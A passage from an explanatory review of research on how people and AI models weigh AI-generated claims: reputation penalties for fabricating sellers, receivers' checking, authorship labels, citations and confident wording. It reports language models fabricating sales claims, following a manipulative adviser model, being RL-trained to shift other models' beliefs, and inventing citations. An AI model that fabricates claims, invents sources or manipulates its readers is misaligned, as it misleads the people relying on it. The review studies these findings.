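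In this formula, *D* is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform forgives, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and λ set the strength of the penalty (this λ is unrelated to the one in MixTalk). With τ at 7.5%, an honest seller who gets mistaken complaints from 5% of buyers incurs no penalty. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for the same excess complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a reputation of 1 as for a seller with a reputation of 0. The rule is harsher on trusted sellers because their buyers are less likely to notice or report a lie.

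Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. The penalty also protected buyers by reducing the sales of dishonest sellers. But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers added a short note after a model's rating fell, telling it to reconsider whatever might have reduced its sales. A version of the note that stayed in place for the rest of the run reduced fabrication by about 60 percentage points for two models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Telling the models in advance that lies hurt their reputation, and therefore their sales, was much less effective.

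A rational speaker would respond to a penalty as soon as it knew the rule, but these models mostly responded after losing reputation and being prompted to think about why, which complicates the argument that penalties deter lying. The researchers also simulated the complaints and chose their error rates. When misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, the rule stops working.

### Teaching receivers when to check

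If receivers waste money on checks, better advice about when to check should help them. Mahmud and colleagues tested this with Grok, which judged claims well but checked too much. They measured its regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best receiver in the tournament facing the same sender in the same episode:

regret = payoff of the best receiver − payoff of this receiver

Worst-case regret is the highest of the average regrets calculated over episodes for each sender. Grok's was 0.30 in the 12-attribute games and 0.23 in the 24-attribute games.

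The researchers collected the best receiver performances from the episodes, favouring those against senders who had also done well. They then calculated how often these receivers checked each attribute when the sender made a claim about it, and how much they spent on checks. They added these figures to Grok's instructions without retraining the model, and capped its spending at 1.25 times the best receivers' average.

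| Change in Grok's results as receiver | 12 attributes | 24 attributes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | −5.1% | −23.6% | −7.8% |
| Average payoff | +0.8% | +6.5% | +3.6% |
| Cost of checks | −3.1% | −18.7% | −9.4% |

The gains came from spending less on checks, not from Grok becoming harder to fool. In the 24-attribute games, Grok saved about 0.05 per episode, but its payoff rose by only about 0.03. The difference implies a small loss of accuracy, about 0.02, although Mahmud and colleagues report none.

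The test was also easier than real use would be. Grok received the same messages the senders had written in the original tournament, so the senders could not adapt. A sender that learned which attributes Grok now rarely checked could make false claims about those.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a stricter approach for groups of AI agents with limited capacity to check claims. When a decision is highly ambiguous, the receiver rejects any proposal whose supporting claims are incomplete or can't be confirmed. Leaving out a checkable claim can then get a proposal rejected even if the receiver would not have audited that claim. This rule would discourage the omissions common in MixTalk, but it would also reject honest senders who have no proof, like some sellers in Dye's model of disclosure.

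### Following advice that a model can tell is bad

A model that can evaluate claims won't necessarily do so. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, tasks with an adviser whose motives they didn't know. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best second-hand deal without falling for a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser was GPT-5, which knew the right answer.

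Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this by 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. The models often followed malicious advice even though they could usually distinguish it from helpful advice when asked directly. On a scale from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), they rated malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54.

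Telling the models that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 points of the loss. A program that split the decision into steps recovered 36 points. The model first chose an action without seeing the advice, then rated the adviser's suggested action without seeing the argument for it. When the two actions differed, the program followed the adviser only if its running estimate of the adviser's usefulness was higher than its estimate of the model's ability. Both remedies also made models ignore good advice, which lowered their scores by 16 and 17 points respectively when the adviser was helpful. The study had only 24 tasks, so the averages are more reliable than the differences between models.

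In MixTalk, by contrast, the instructions told receivers to treat the sender's statement as potentially strategic. Receivers without that warning might have done worse.

### How much the receiver affects the result

A model's persuasiveness score also depends on whom it has to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its test on the theory of Bayesian persuasion and uses 475 claims from existing collections of human debates and arguments. One model argued for a claim, and another rated its own position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) before and after reading the argument. The test did not verify the arguing model's statements or commit it in advance to a reporting rule, so in practice it is closer to cheap talk than to Bayesian persuasion.

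| Sender | Receiver | Shift after one message | Shift after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B after training | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |
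| Llama 3.2 3B after training | Mistral 7B | 1.45 | 1.67 |

Cheng and You conclude that more capable models persuade better, especially when they can adapt over several rounds. They also trained the small Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it moved the receiver towards the claim. This nearly doubled its effect over three rounds on the receiver used in training, and the improvement carried over to Mistral, a receiver it had not been trained with.

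But for a single message, the receiver mattered more than the sender. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. Mistral might have shifted somewhat even after an irrelevant message, and a control condition like those in the human experiments would measure that. A ranking of persuaders based on one receiver may therefore reflect that receiver's quirks.

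To check realism, 45 people read 149 transcripts of conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama and assessed how Llama's position changed. They found the changes generally reasonable in direction and size. This makes Llama a plausible receiver, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded the readers themselves.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Cheng and You's study, built games from records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game, a prosecutor reveals evidence to a model acting as the court. Large models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Smaller ones did so less consistently, including Llama 3.1 8B, which Cheng and You had used as their main receiver. People often depart from the rule in systematic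 ways. For example, someone who underreacts to evidence might treat a fact that should multiply the odds of guilt by 4 as if it multiplied them by only 2.

Cheng and colleagues wrote such tendencies as equations and found that large models could follow them when instructed. Small models needed training, which reduced their deviation from the equations by 26.5% in settings they had not practised. Small models trained to persuade receivers with a variety of these tendencies shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian receivers, even when they had to persuade GPT-5-mini.

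## Whether a label naming AI as the author weakens an argument

Suppose a news site shows all its readers the same argument for the congestion charge, but tells half of them that an AI wrote it and the other half that a transport economist did. The two groups should change their minds by different amounts if the source view is right, and by about the same amount if the evidence view is right. An authorship label, a notice that an AI or a human wrote the message, is the simplest way to test the two views against each other.

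Researchers give readers the same text with randomly assigned author labels and measure how much their beliefs change. They also ask readers who they think wrote it, because researchers can learn little from a label that nobody noticed or believed. Some experiments also include an unlabelled version. Comparing the AI label with the human label shows whether readers favour one kind of author. Comparing the AI label with no label better predicts the effect of a law requiring AI labels, because human writing would usually stay unlabelled.

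### Policy arguments with three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short message supporting a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose these little-discussed policies because people are easier to persuade when they have no firm opinion. GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Some participants read that the author was an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, some that it was a human policy expert with the same training, and some read nothing about the author.

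Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. Everyone read a persuasive message, so part of that rise could be drift, but drift should affect all three groups equally. Most people believed the label they were shown (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label). Of those shown no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

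The AI label made no detectable difference to support, to ratings of the message's accuracy or to people's willingness to share it. But this doesn't show that the label has no effect, because a small enough study can miss even a large one. To show that two labels are equivalent, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check whether the whole range of plausible differences, usually a 90% interval, falls inside that limit. The results of Gallegos and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. A natural limit is 3 points, the difference they designed the study to detect.

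| Comparison | Difference in belief change | 90% interval | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label and no label | +0.1 | −1.4 to +1.7 | Yes |
| AI label and human label | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.5 | Yes |
| AI label and human label, without people who disbelieved them | −1.8 | −3.4 to −0.2 | No |

A limit of 3 points is generous, since it is almost a third of the average effect of the messages. With a limit of 2 points, only the comparison with no label would pass. There is therefore good evidence that an AI label does little compared with no label, but weaker evidence that readers are indifferent between an AI and a human expert.

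The last row may also overstate how persuasive the human label was, because it leaves out 57 people who disbelieved that label but only 29 who disbelieved the AI label. Readers who doubted that a human had written the message may also have found it less convincing, so removing them could raise the human-label group's average. Among older participants, the AI label did seem to weaken the message, which moved them an estimated 3.1 points less than it did under the human label.

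Both labels also described the author as an expert, so the study did not test a label that said only "AI-generated". In an earlier version of the paper, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) say they had GPT-4o use evidence and expert endorsements. Each message therefore contained its own credibility cues, and readers may have had less need to rely on the author's credibility.

### Conversations with a supposed human

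Boissin and colleagues had 955 participants spend two rounds discussing a dubious belief with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. Neither the label nor the writing style made a detectable difference to these drops.

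Boissin and colleagues found no effect and also measured the evidence against one. They calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data, and it favoured the model with no effect by about 518,000 to 1. However, the other model had six extra terms, covering the introduction, the writing style, and their interactions with each other and with the type of belief. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against an effect of the introduction alone would be about 9 to 1, which is fairly strong but much weaker than the combined figure.

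Some participants in the "expert" group also doubted that they were talking with a human. In the final comments, 45% of the group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If the human label affects only people who believe it, the experiment would have understated its effect. The result held when the researchers excluded participants who suspected an AI, although those suspicions may have depended on how the conversation went.

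*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and did find a difference. The researchers recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the Covid vaccine and had them discuss a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew they were talking with an AI. Another believed they were talking with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

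Confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human label, relative to a control group that discussed the fire service. The 5.9-point difference has a 95% interval from 2.6 to 9.2. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, although Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to do better, partly because people might see a machine as neutral.

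The reported gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in their group, but had no reason to exclude similarly suspicious people from the AI group. With those 87 included, the gap would have been about 4 points if they had moved only as far as the AI group, and less than 2 if they had not moved at all.

Boissin and colleagues' design could therefore hide a real effect of the label, and Ballot and colleagues' could inflate one. A modest advantage for a human partner would fit both results. Ballot and colleagues suggest the results may also differ because people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, or because people became warier of chatbots between the two studies. A second model also rewrote the replies in both conditions to sound human, which made them less polite. People may accept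 bluntness more readily from a journalist than from a chatbot, although Boissin and colleagues found no sign that a human-like style worked better under one label than the other.

The human's supposed expertise may matter too. *Artificial Influence?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,690 Americans with a false or unsupported belief talked with ChatGPT. The researchers labeled it as ChatGPT, as an expert on the topic, or as a fellow survey respondent who disagreed. Compared with the fellow respondent label, the expert label reduced people's certainty significantly more, but the ChatGPT label did not. This suggests that people respond to a source's expertise more than to whether it is human. The result does not prove that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label, because two very similar effects can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance.

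Older research also points to a small average difference. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they influenced perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. The experiments ranged from newscasts to live chats, so the average may combine settings where AI does better with settings where it does worse.

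### Lower ratings with little change in belief

Labels have clearer effects when researchers ask readers to judge an argument than when they measure how much it changes readers' views. *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (2024) tested arguments about health, finance and politics. Participants rated them as less persuasive under an AI label than under the equivalent human label, whether or not the label mentioned expertise. They preferred arguments based on statistics to those based on stories, but the type of argument mostly did not change the effect of the label. Participants' attitudes to AI did not change it either. This is hard to reconcile with the view that source credibility explains the effect, since people who like AI should have less reason to rate its arguments lower.

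An argument that readers rate as unpersuasive may still change their minds. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) measured both how readers rated an article and how much they supported the policy it discussed. Their sample is unusually good because they drew 3,861 British adults at random from an address-based panel instead of relying on people who sign up for online studies. The article was about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and was laid out like a BBC News page. For half of the participants, it ended with an icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

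| Outcome | Effect of the label | As a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (5-point scale) | −0.16 | −4.1% |
| Interest in learning more (4-point scale) | −0.10 | −3.2% |
| Support for the policy (5-point scale) | −0.02, not significant | −0.6% |
| Concern about online misinformation (5-point scale) | −0.01, not significant | −0.4% |

The results imply that the label reduced support by less than about 3% of the scale, if at all. But every participant read an article, and the researchers asked about support only afterwards, so we don't know whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to weaken. Half the participants also read a balanced version, which did not try to persuade them.

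Familiarity with generative AI seems to reduce the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Before the article, half the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. Among them, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 among the rest. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They collected their data in mid-2024, when about half of the participants they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the penalty may be smaller now. But people who have used chatbots more have also seen more of their mistakes, which could make the penalty larger.

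The Bayesian model of the congestion charge shows how an AI label can affect people's beliefs as well as their ratings of an argument. Suppose the label lowers the resident's confidence that the speaker is an honest expert from 50% to 45%, a drop about as large as the one in perceived accuracy. A bare claim that the charge cuts traffic would then raise the resident's belief from 50% to 61.6%, instead of 63.3%. If the resident also checked a study, as in the earlier example, the label would lower the resident's final belief by less than 1 percentage point.

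A reader who follows the source view perfectly would therefore show a visible drop in trust and a drop in belief of less than 2 points. Gallegos and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of 3 points, so it could have missed a drop that small. Their result rules out the idea that an AI label makes people dismiss an argument, but it doesn't show that people ignore the source.

A label can properly test the source view only if it changes trust by a large amount. The warnings that ChatGPT was biased against participants' own party came closer to doing that. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that people who saw the stronger warning rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and changed their minds less.

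Strong arguments may also partly offset the effect of an AI label. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but good arguments made up for some of the loss. In Karabelnicoff and Madsen's study of office emails, however, a ChatGPT label made strong and weak arguments less persuasive by about the same amount. This drop was the largest in any of these studies of belief, but participants were predicting someone else's reaction. They may have thought that other people mind AI more than they themselves do, or that a colleague who needs ChatGPT to write an email has not thought much about the advice.

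### News stories and unnoticed bylines

News researchers have studied AI labels for longer than persuasion researchers have, and their reviews of the evidence appear to disagree. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 31 studies and found that AI-labelled news had a small but statistically significant penalty in both source and message credibility. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024), also found a small negative effect on credibility across 30 experiments. But Licenji and Hoxha, in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), reviewed 47 studies and concluded that no consistent "AI penalty" existed, because most comparisons showed no difference.

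These conclusions are compatible. Suppose an AI label lowers credibility ratings by a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment with 200 readers per version would detect this only about one time in six. Most such experiments would find no significant difference, and a reviewer who tallied their results would see no consistent effect. Combining the data from 30 of them would almost certainly reveal it, though the combined estimate could be too high if researchers published drops in credibility more readily than null results.

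Kim and colleagues also found that the penalty for an AI label was larger when a human had written the article. Perhaps readers notice that the style doesn't match the label, or perhaps they already rate AI writing lower, so the label makes less difference. The experiments by Gallegos, Boissin and Ballot and their colleagues all used AI-written text, so they may have tested the label where its effect tends to be smaller. However, Kim and colleagues studied ratings of news, and the same may not hold for belief change.

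Many news readers don't take in the label. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, showed 820 Americans a story about the weather or the stock market, with a byline naming either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some participants first had to spend five seconds on instructions that named the author. In that group, 97.6% later remembered the algorithm correctly and 98.5% the human, compared with no more than 53% of participants who saw only the byline.

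The label affected credibility only when the instructions had pointed out the author. In that group, readers gave the human's story 5.1 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the algorithm's 4.6. The gap in authenticity was larger, at 5.2 against 4.4, but "authentic" is ambiguous when applied to a machine's writing, and a reader could call a story inauthentic while believing every figure in it. Overall, the label made no significant difference to nine of the eleven individual ratings, including accuracy, fairness and bias. It also made no difference whether the story gave only figures or added a contentious claim, such as crediting President Biden's policies for a rise in the stock market.

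An experiment with an inconspicuous byline can therefore find no effect simply because participants didn't notice the byline. Pointing out the author solves that problem, but five seconds of instructions about authorship also give participants a good idea of what the researchers are studying, and some may then give the answers they think the researchers expect. Inattention can't explain the findings of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants overwhelmingly believed the labels and were still persuaded to about the same extent whichever label they saw.

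### What readers take the label to mean

The label "AI-generated" could mean that a journalist used ChatGPT to tidy up a draft or that nobody read the text before publication. Readers often assume the latter. Wang and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had done everything. Licenji and Hoxha found that scepticism seemed more likely when a notice implied full automation and didn't mention human oversight. Readers in an experiment described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced" ones.

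Headlines resemble the bare estimates used in research on algorithm aversion and appreciation, so a label should matter more for a headline than for a full argument. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment here varied the length of the text while keeping the labels the same.

Labels have a clearer effect on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments in which labels on posts with misleading AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only because a camera recorded something that happened. If the resident sees a picture of empty streets in a city with a congestion charge and then learns that an AI made it, the picture no longer supports anything. Even the evidence view therefore predicts that labels should matter for images, although an argument that people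 drive less when driving costs more is just as good if an AI wrote it.

AI labels may affect true and false written claims about facts differently. In an experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight health posts in the style of the social media platform Weibo. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from accurate information and four from known rumours. Some posts carried a red notice identifying them as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones, making people worse at telling them apart.

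One possible explanation is the machine heuristic. Readers may have thought AI was objective, which made factual-sounding rumours more believable, but also poor at explaining things, which made the accurate posts less believable. A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pilot study to choose accurate posts that people found believable and false posts that people doubted. If the notice pushed every rating towards the middle of the scale, accurate posts would fall and false ones would rise, even if nobody thought AI was objective. Testing rumours that people already find convincing would separate the two explanations, because the notice should lower their ratings if uncertainty is the cause.

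*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) tested a misleading article on trickle-down economics, the idea that benefits for the rich eventually reach everyone else. The article influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

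## Whether citations and signs of confidence earn the trust they get

A chatbot might tell a resident that a congestion charge cut traffic by a fifth, and cite a study by author and year. That citation deserves trust only if the study exists and supports the claim. The chatbot may have invented the study, or cited a real one that measured air quality instead of traffic. The resident can't tell without looking up the study and reading it.

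Costello and colleagues found that believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds more after messages that cited sources. The believers may have responded to the evidence or only to the appearance of evidence. If the evidence matters, a supporting citation should persuade people more than an irrelevant one, at least when they open it. An irrelevant or invented citation should work about as well if only the appearance matters.

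### Relevant, random and broken citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website. Each answer was at most three sentences long and came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions. The website showed both kinds as bracketed numbers and revealed a link's address only when someone hovered over its number.

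Participants rated their trust in answers on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none. Random citations scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, or about 0.13 above no citations. A difference that small could easily be chance in a study of this size, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust.

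The 0.27-point gap in ratings between answers with relevant citations and answers with random ones is also doubtful. Participants could tell whether a citation was relevant only by moving the mouse over it, and they did so in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). To produce the whole gap, random citations would have had to lower ratings by about 2.7 points when people looked at them. But answers whose random citations people had looked at averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

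Chance differences between the groups could explain most of the gap in trust between relevant and random citations. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If 30% of the variation in ratings arose because some people were more trusting than others, the margins of error should be almost twice as wide. Relevant citations would still have a detectable effect, but their advantage over random ones could be due to chance. The simplest interpretation is that a bracketed number raises trust a little whatever it links to, because people rarely check the link.

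Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. They used Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. People trusted the answers more when they came with references, and it made no detectable difference whether the references were all valid. But most of the invalid versions had only one broken or invented reference, so a participant who opened a different one would have found nothing wrong. References clearly increased trust for only three of the nine questions.

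The two studies found different relationships between trust and checking citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had looked at, perhaps because they checked the answers they already doubted. In Li and Aral's, people who trusted the AI more clicked more often but spent less time on each question. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity instead of doubt. Neither study measured whether people's beliefs changed, so readers might have rated a cited answer as more trustworthy without being more convinced by it.

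### Why more citations look better

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied which answers people prefer when they ask their own questions. Their website showed users two answers side by side, from unnamed AI systems that could search the web, and let them vote for the better one. In seven weeks they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes. They analysed the votes with a model in which the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B is

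P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + β*x*))

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the general strengths of the two systems, *x* is the difference between their answers on some feature, such as number of citations, and β is the weight users seem to give that feature. The researchers put the differences on a common scale. If the systems are equally strong and A is ahead by one unit, β alone determines how often A wins.

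| Feature | β | How often an answer wins with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |

The last two rows come from about 800 conversations. A language model compared each claim in them with the page cited for it. Irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no detectable association, which could mean that users disliked them or that there were too few to measure.

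These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. A system that searches more widely might write better answers and also collect more irrelevant sources. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were near misses, such as a page on the right subject that didn't quite support the answer's claim, which only a careful reader would notice. Users did pay some attention to where citations came from. They tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and were less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question.

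The number of references a chatbot gives, which a reader might take as a sign of strong evidence, may depend more on how the chatbot works than on the evidence. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots 30 questions, five times each, in July 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references every time, while DeepSeek-V3 gave 2.1 on average.

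Readers can still reasonably give some weight to a citation they haven't opened. Suppose 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones come with a citation. Seeing one then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. But if a chatbot adds citations to every answer, their presence doesn't help readers judge whether an answer is correct. Training chatbots on votes like those in Search Arena could make this problem worse by rewarding them for adding citations of any kind.

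### How often people open the sources

The best behavioural evidence comes from the web browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025, which Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18% of these adults' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary Google displays above the ordinary results. They clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to results pages with a summary.

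They also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, versus 15% without one) and were more likely to end their browsing session (26% versus 16%). The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for query length and type, although people may still have searched for different things. Someone could also check a summary by opening an ordinary result, so the 1% figure doesn't cover every kind of checking.

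The study may have missed some clicks on sources because the researchers recreated the search pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed, and recorded at most three cited sources for each. In more recent data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reported by Search Engine Land, the click rate for AI Overviews was 1.3% in December 2025 and 2.4% in February 2026.

The low share of people who click through from chatbots to news sources partly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas said that about 4% of people across 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts this 4% with the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news,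 but the 4% is a share of all respondents. About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so the 4% would be roughly 40% of those users.

This estimate probably overstates what people do, because they may misremember or give the answer that makes them look careful. People who get news from chatbots are also unusually interested in news.

People seem to check more when they have a reason to. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge whether chatbots' answers were accurate. Of the nine chatbots, students checked ChatGPT's references at the highest rates, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. In the experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with an AI's help and saw about 26 citations each. Those who had to click on a badge to see a source's details did so about four times on average. In both studies, people looked at far more sources than Google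 users did but still ignored most of the sources they were shown.

### How many false citations readers would catch

How much this matters depends on how often AI citations are wrong. Two of the nine answers Li and Aral collected from Google in January 2024 had invented references, but nine answers are far too few to estimate an error rate. Ouyang and Narechania rated the accuracy of the references in their study from 1 to 4, and gave the lowest score to any that did not exist or could not be opened. ChatGPT's references averaged 3.25 and those of Qwen3, a Chinese model, averaged 2.27. These scores show large differences between systems, but they don't measure the share of references that were invented, because a real but inaccurate source also scores badly.

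Suppose that 1,000 people each receive a chatbot answer containing one false citation, and that 3 in 100 of them open just one of the answer's sources, chosen at random. Everyone who opens the false citation notices if the source doesn't exist, but only half notice if it is a real page that doesn't support the claim.

| Answer that each person receives | Open any source | Open the false citation | Notice the problem |
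|---|---|---|---|
| One citation, to a source that doesn't exist | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Five citations, one to a source that doesn't exist | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Five citations, one to a real page that doesn't support the claim | 30 | 6 | 3 |

Adding four good citations reduces the number of people who catch the invented one from 30 to 6, and may also make the answer look more credible.

Suppose software checks every citation before anyone sees the answer. If it only tests whether sources exist, it catches invented ones but misses real pages that don't support the claim. If it also compares pages with claims and catches 80% of false citations, it can warn 800 of the 1,000 people. That detection rate could also deter an operator from deliberately inventing sources, if the operator had enough to lose from being caught.

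The software would also flag some good citations by mistake. If it flagged 5% of them, that would be 200 of the 4,000 good citations in these answers, and a fifth of its warnings would be wrong. If only one answer in ten contained a false citation, the software would catch 80 false citations and flag 245 good ones, so about three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The software therefore has to become more accurate as chatbots make fewer citation errors if its warnings are to stay useful.

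Even perfect software of this kind would not prove that an answer is true. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a correctly cited passage can itself be false, or misleading without its context. Accurate citations can also be one-sided, as when the camera firm chose favourable studies.

Finding a false citation may do less damage to trust than one might expect. Ding and colleagues found that people who had looked at a random citation showed no detectable drop in trust in later answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how AI fabrications had affected their trust, and 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

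### Detail and confident wording

A confident tone is even easier to produce than a citation, because it needs no source that readers can open. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested the detail and confidence of AI responses together in an experiment with 304 Americans. Participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response to each. They could not choose 50, so they had to take a side.

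Short responses had one key fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while detailed responses had at least two of each. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the responses to sound hedged or very confident without changing their content.

| Wording | Typical phrase | Average move towards the AI's position | How much people felt the AI influenced them (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "I'm not sure" | 10.6 | 56.7 |
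| Plain | None | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Very confident | "Undoubtedly" | 13.2 | 61.9 |

Compared with hedged wording, plain wording also roughly doubled the odds that people would switch sides, while very confident wording made no detectable difference. The researchers didn't compare plain and very confident wording directly, so it is less certain that plain wording is the more persuasive of the two. Still, there is no sign that adding words like "undoubtedly" makes a plain statement more persuasive.

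Detailed responses persuaded people more than short ones. The paper reports an average of 11.6 points for both, which must be a mistake. If 11.6 is the figure for short responses, the averages for the two tasks imply about 14.7 for detailed ones, about 3 points more. But the detailed responses had more facts and statistics as well as more citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

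Discounting a hedged claim is sensible if the AI hedges only when it is less likely to be right. In this experiment, however, the AI was correct about every factual claim, whatever its tone. The share of participants on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, so a fifth of final answers were still wrong. Hedging can therefore keep people from correcting a wrong answer when the AI is right. The experiment can't show whether a confident tone makes people more likely to believe false claims, because the AI made none.

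About 10% of the time, participants misunderstood which side the AI had taken. This partly explains why people's beliefs moved against the AI's position in 19.3% of all trials. When the researchers instead counted moves against the position participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2%. The wording had no detectable effect on how often people misunderstood.

Li and Aral tested a visual sign of confidence. They highlighted statements in green if Google had found similar content online, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust fell when answers had both colors, and fell more when they had only orange. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but they didn't test green alone. Some of the lost trust was also justified, because other sources disputed some of the claims highlighted in orange.

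### Credibility scores from an AI

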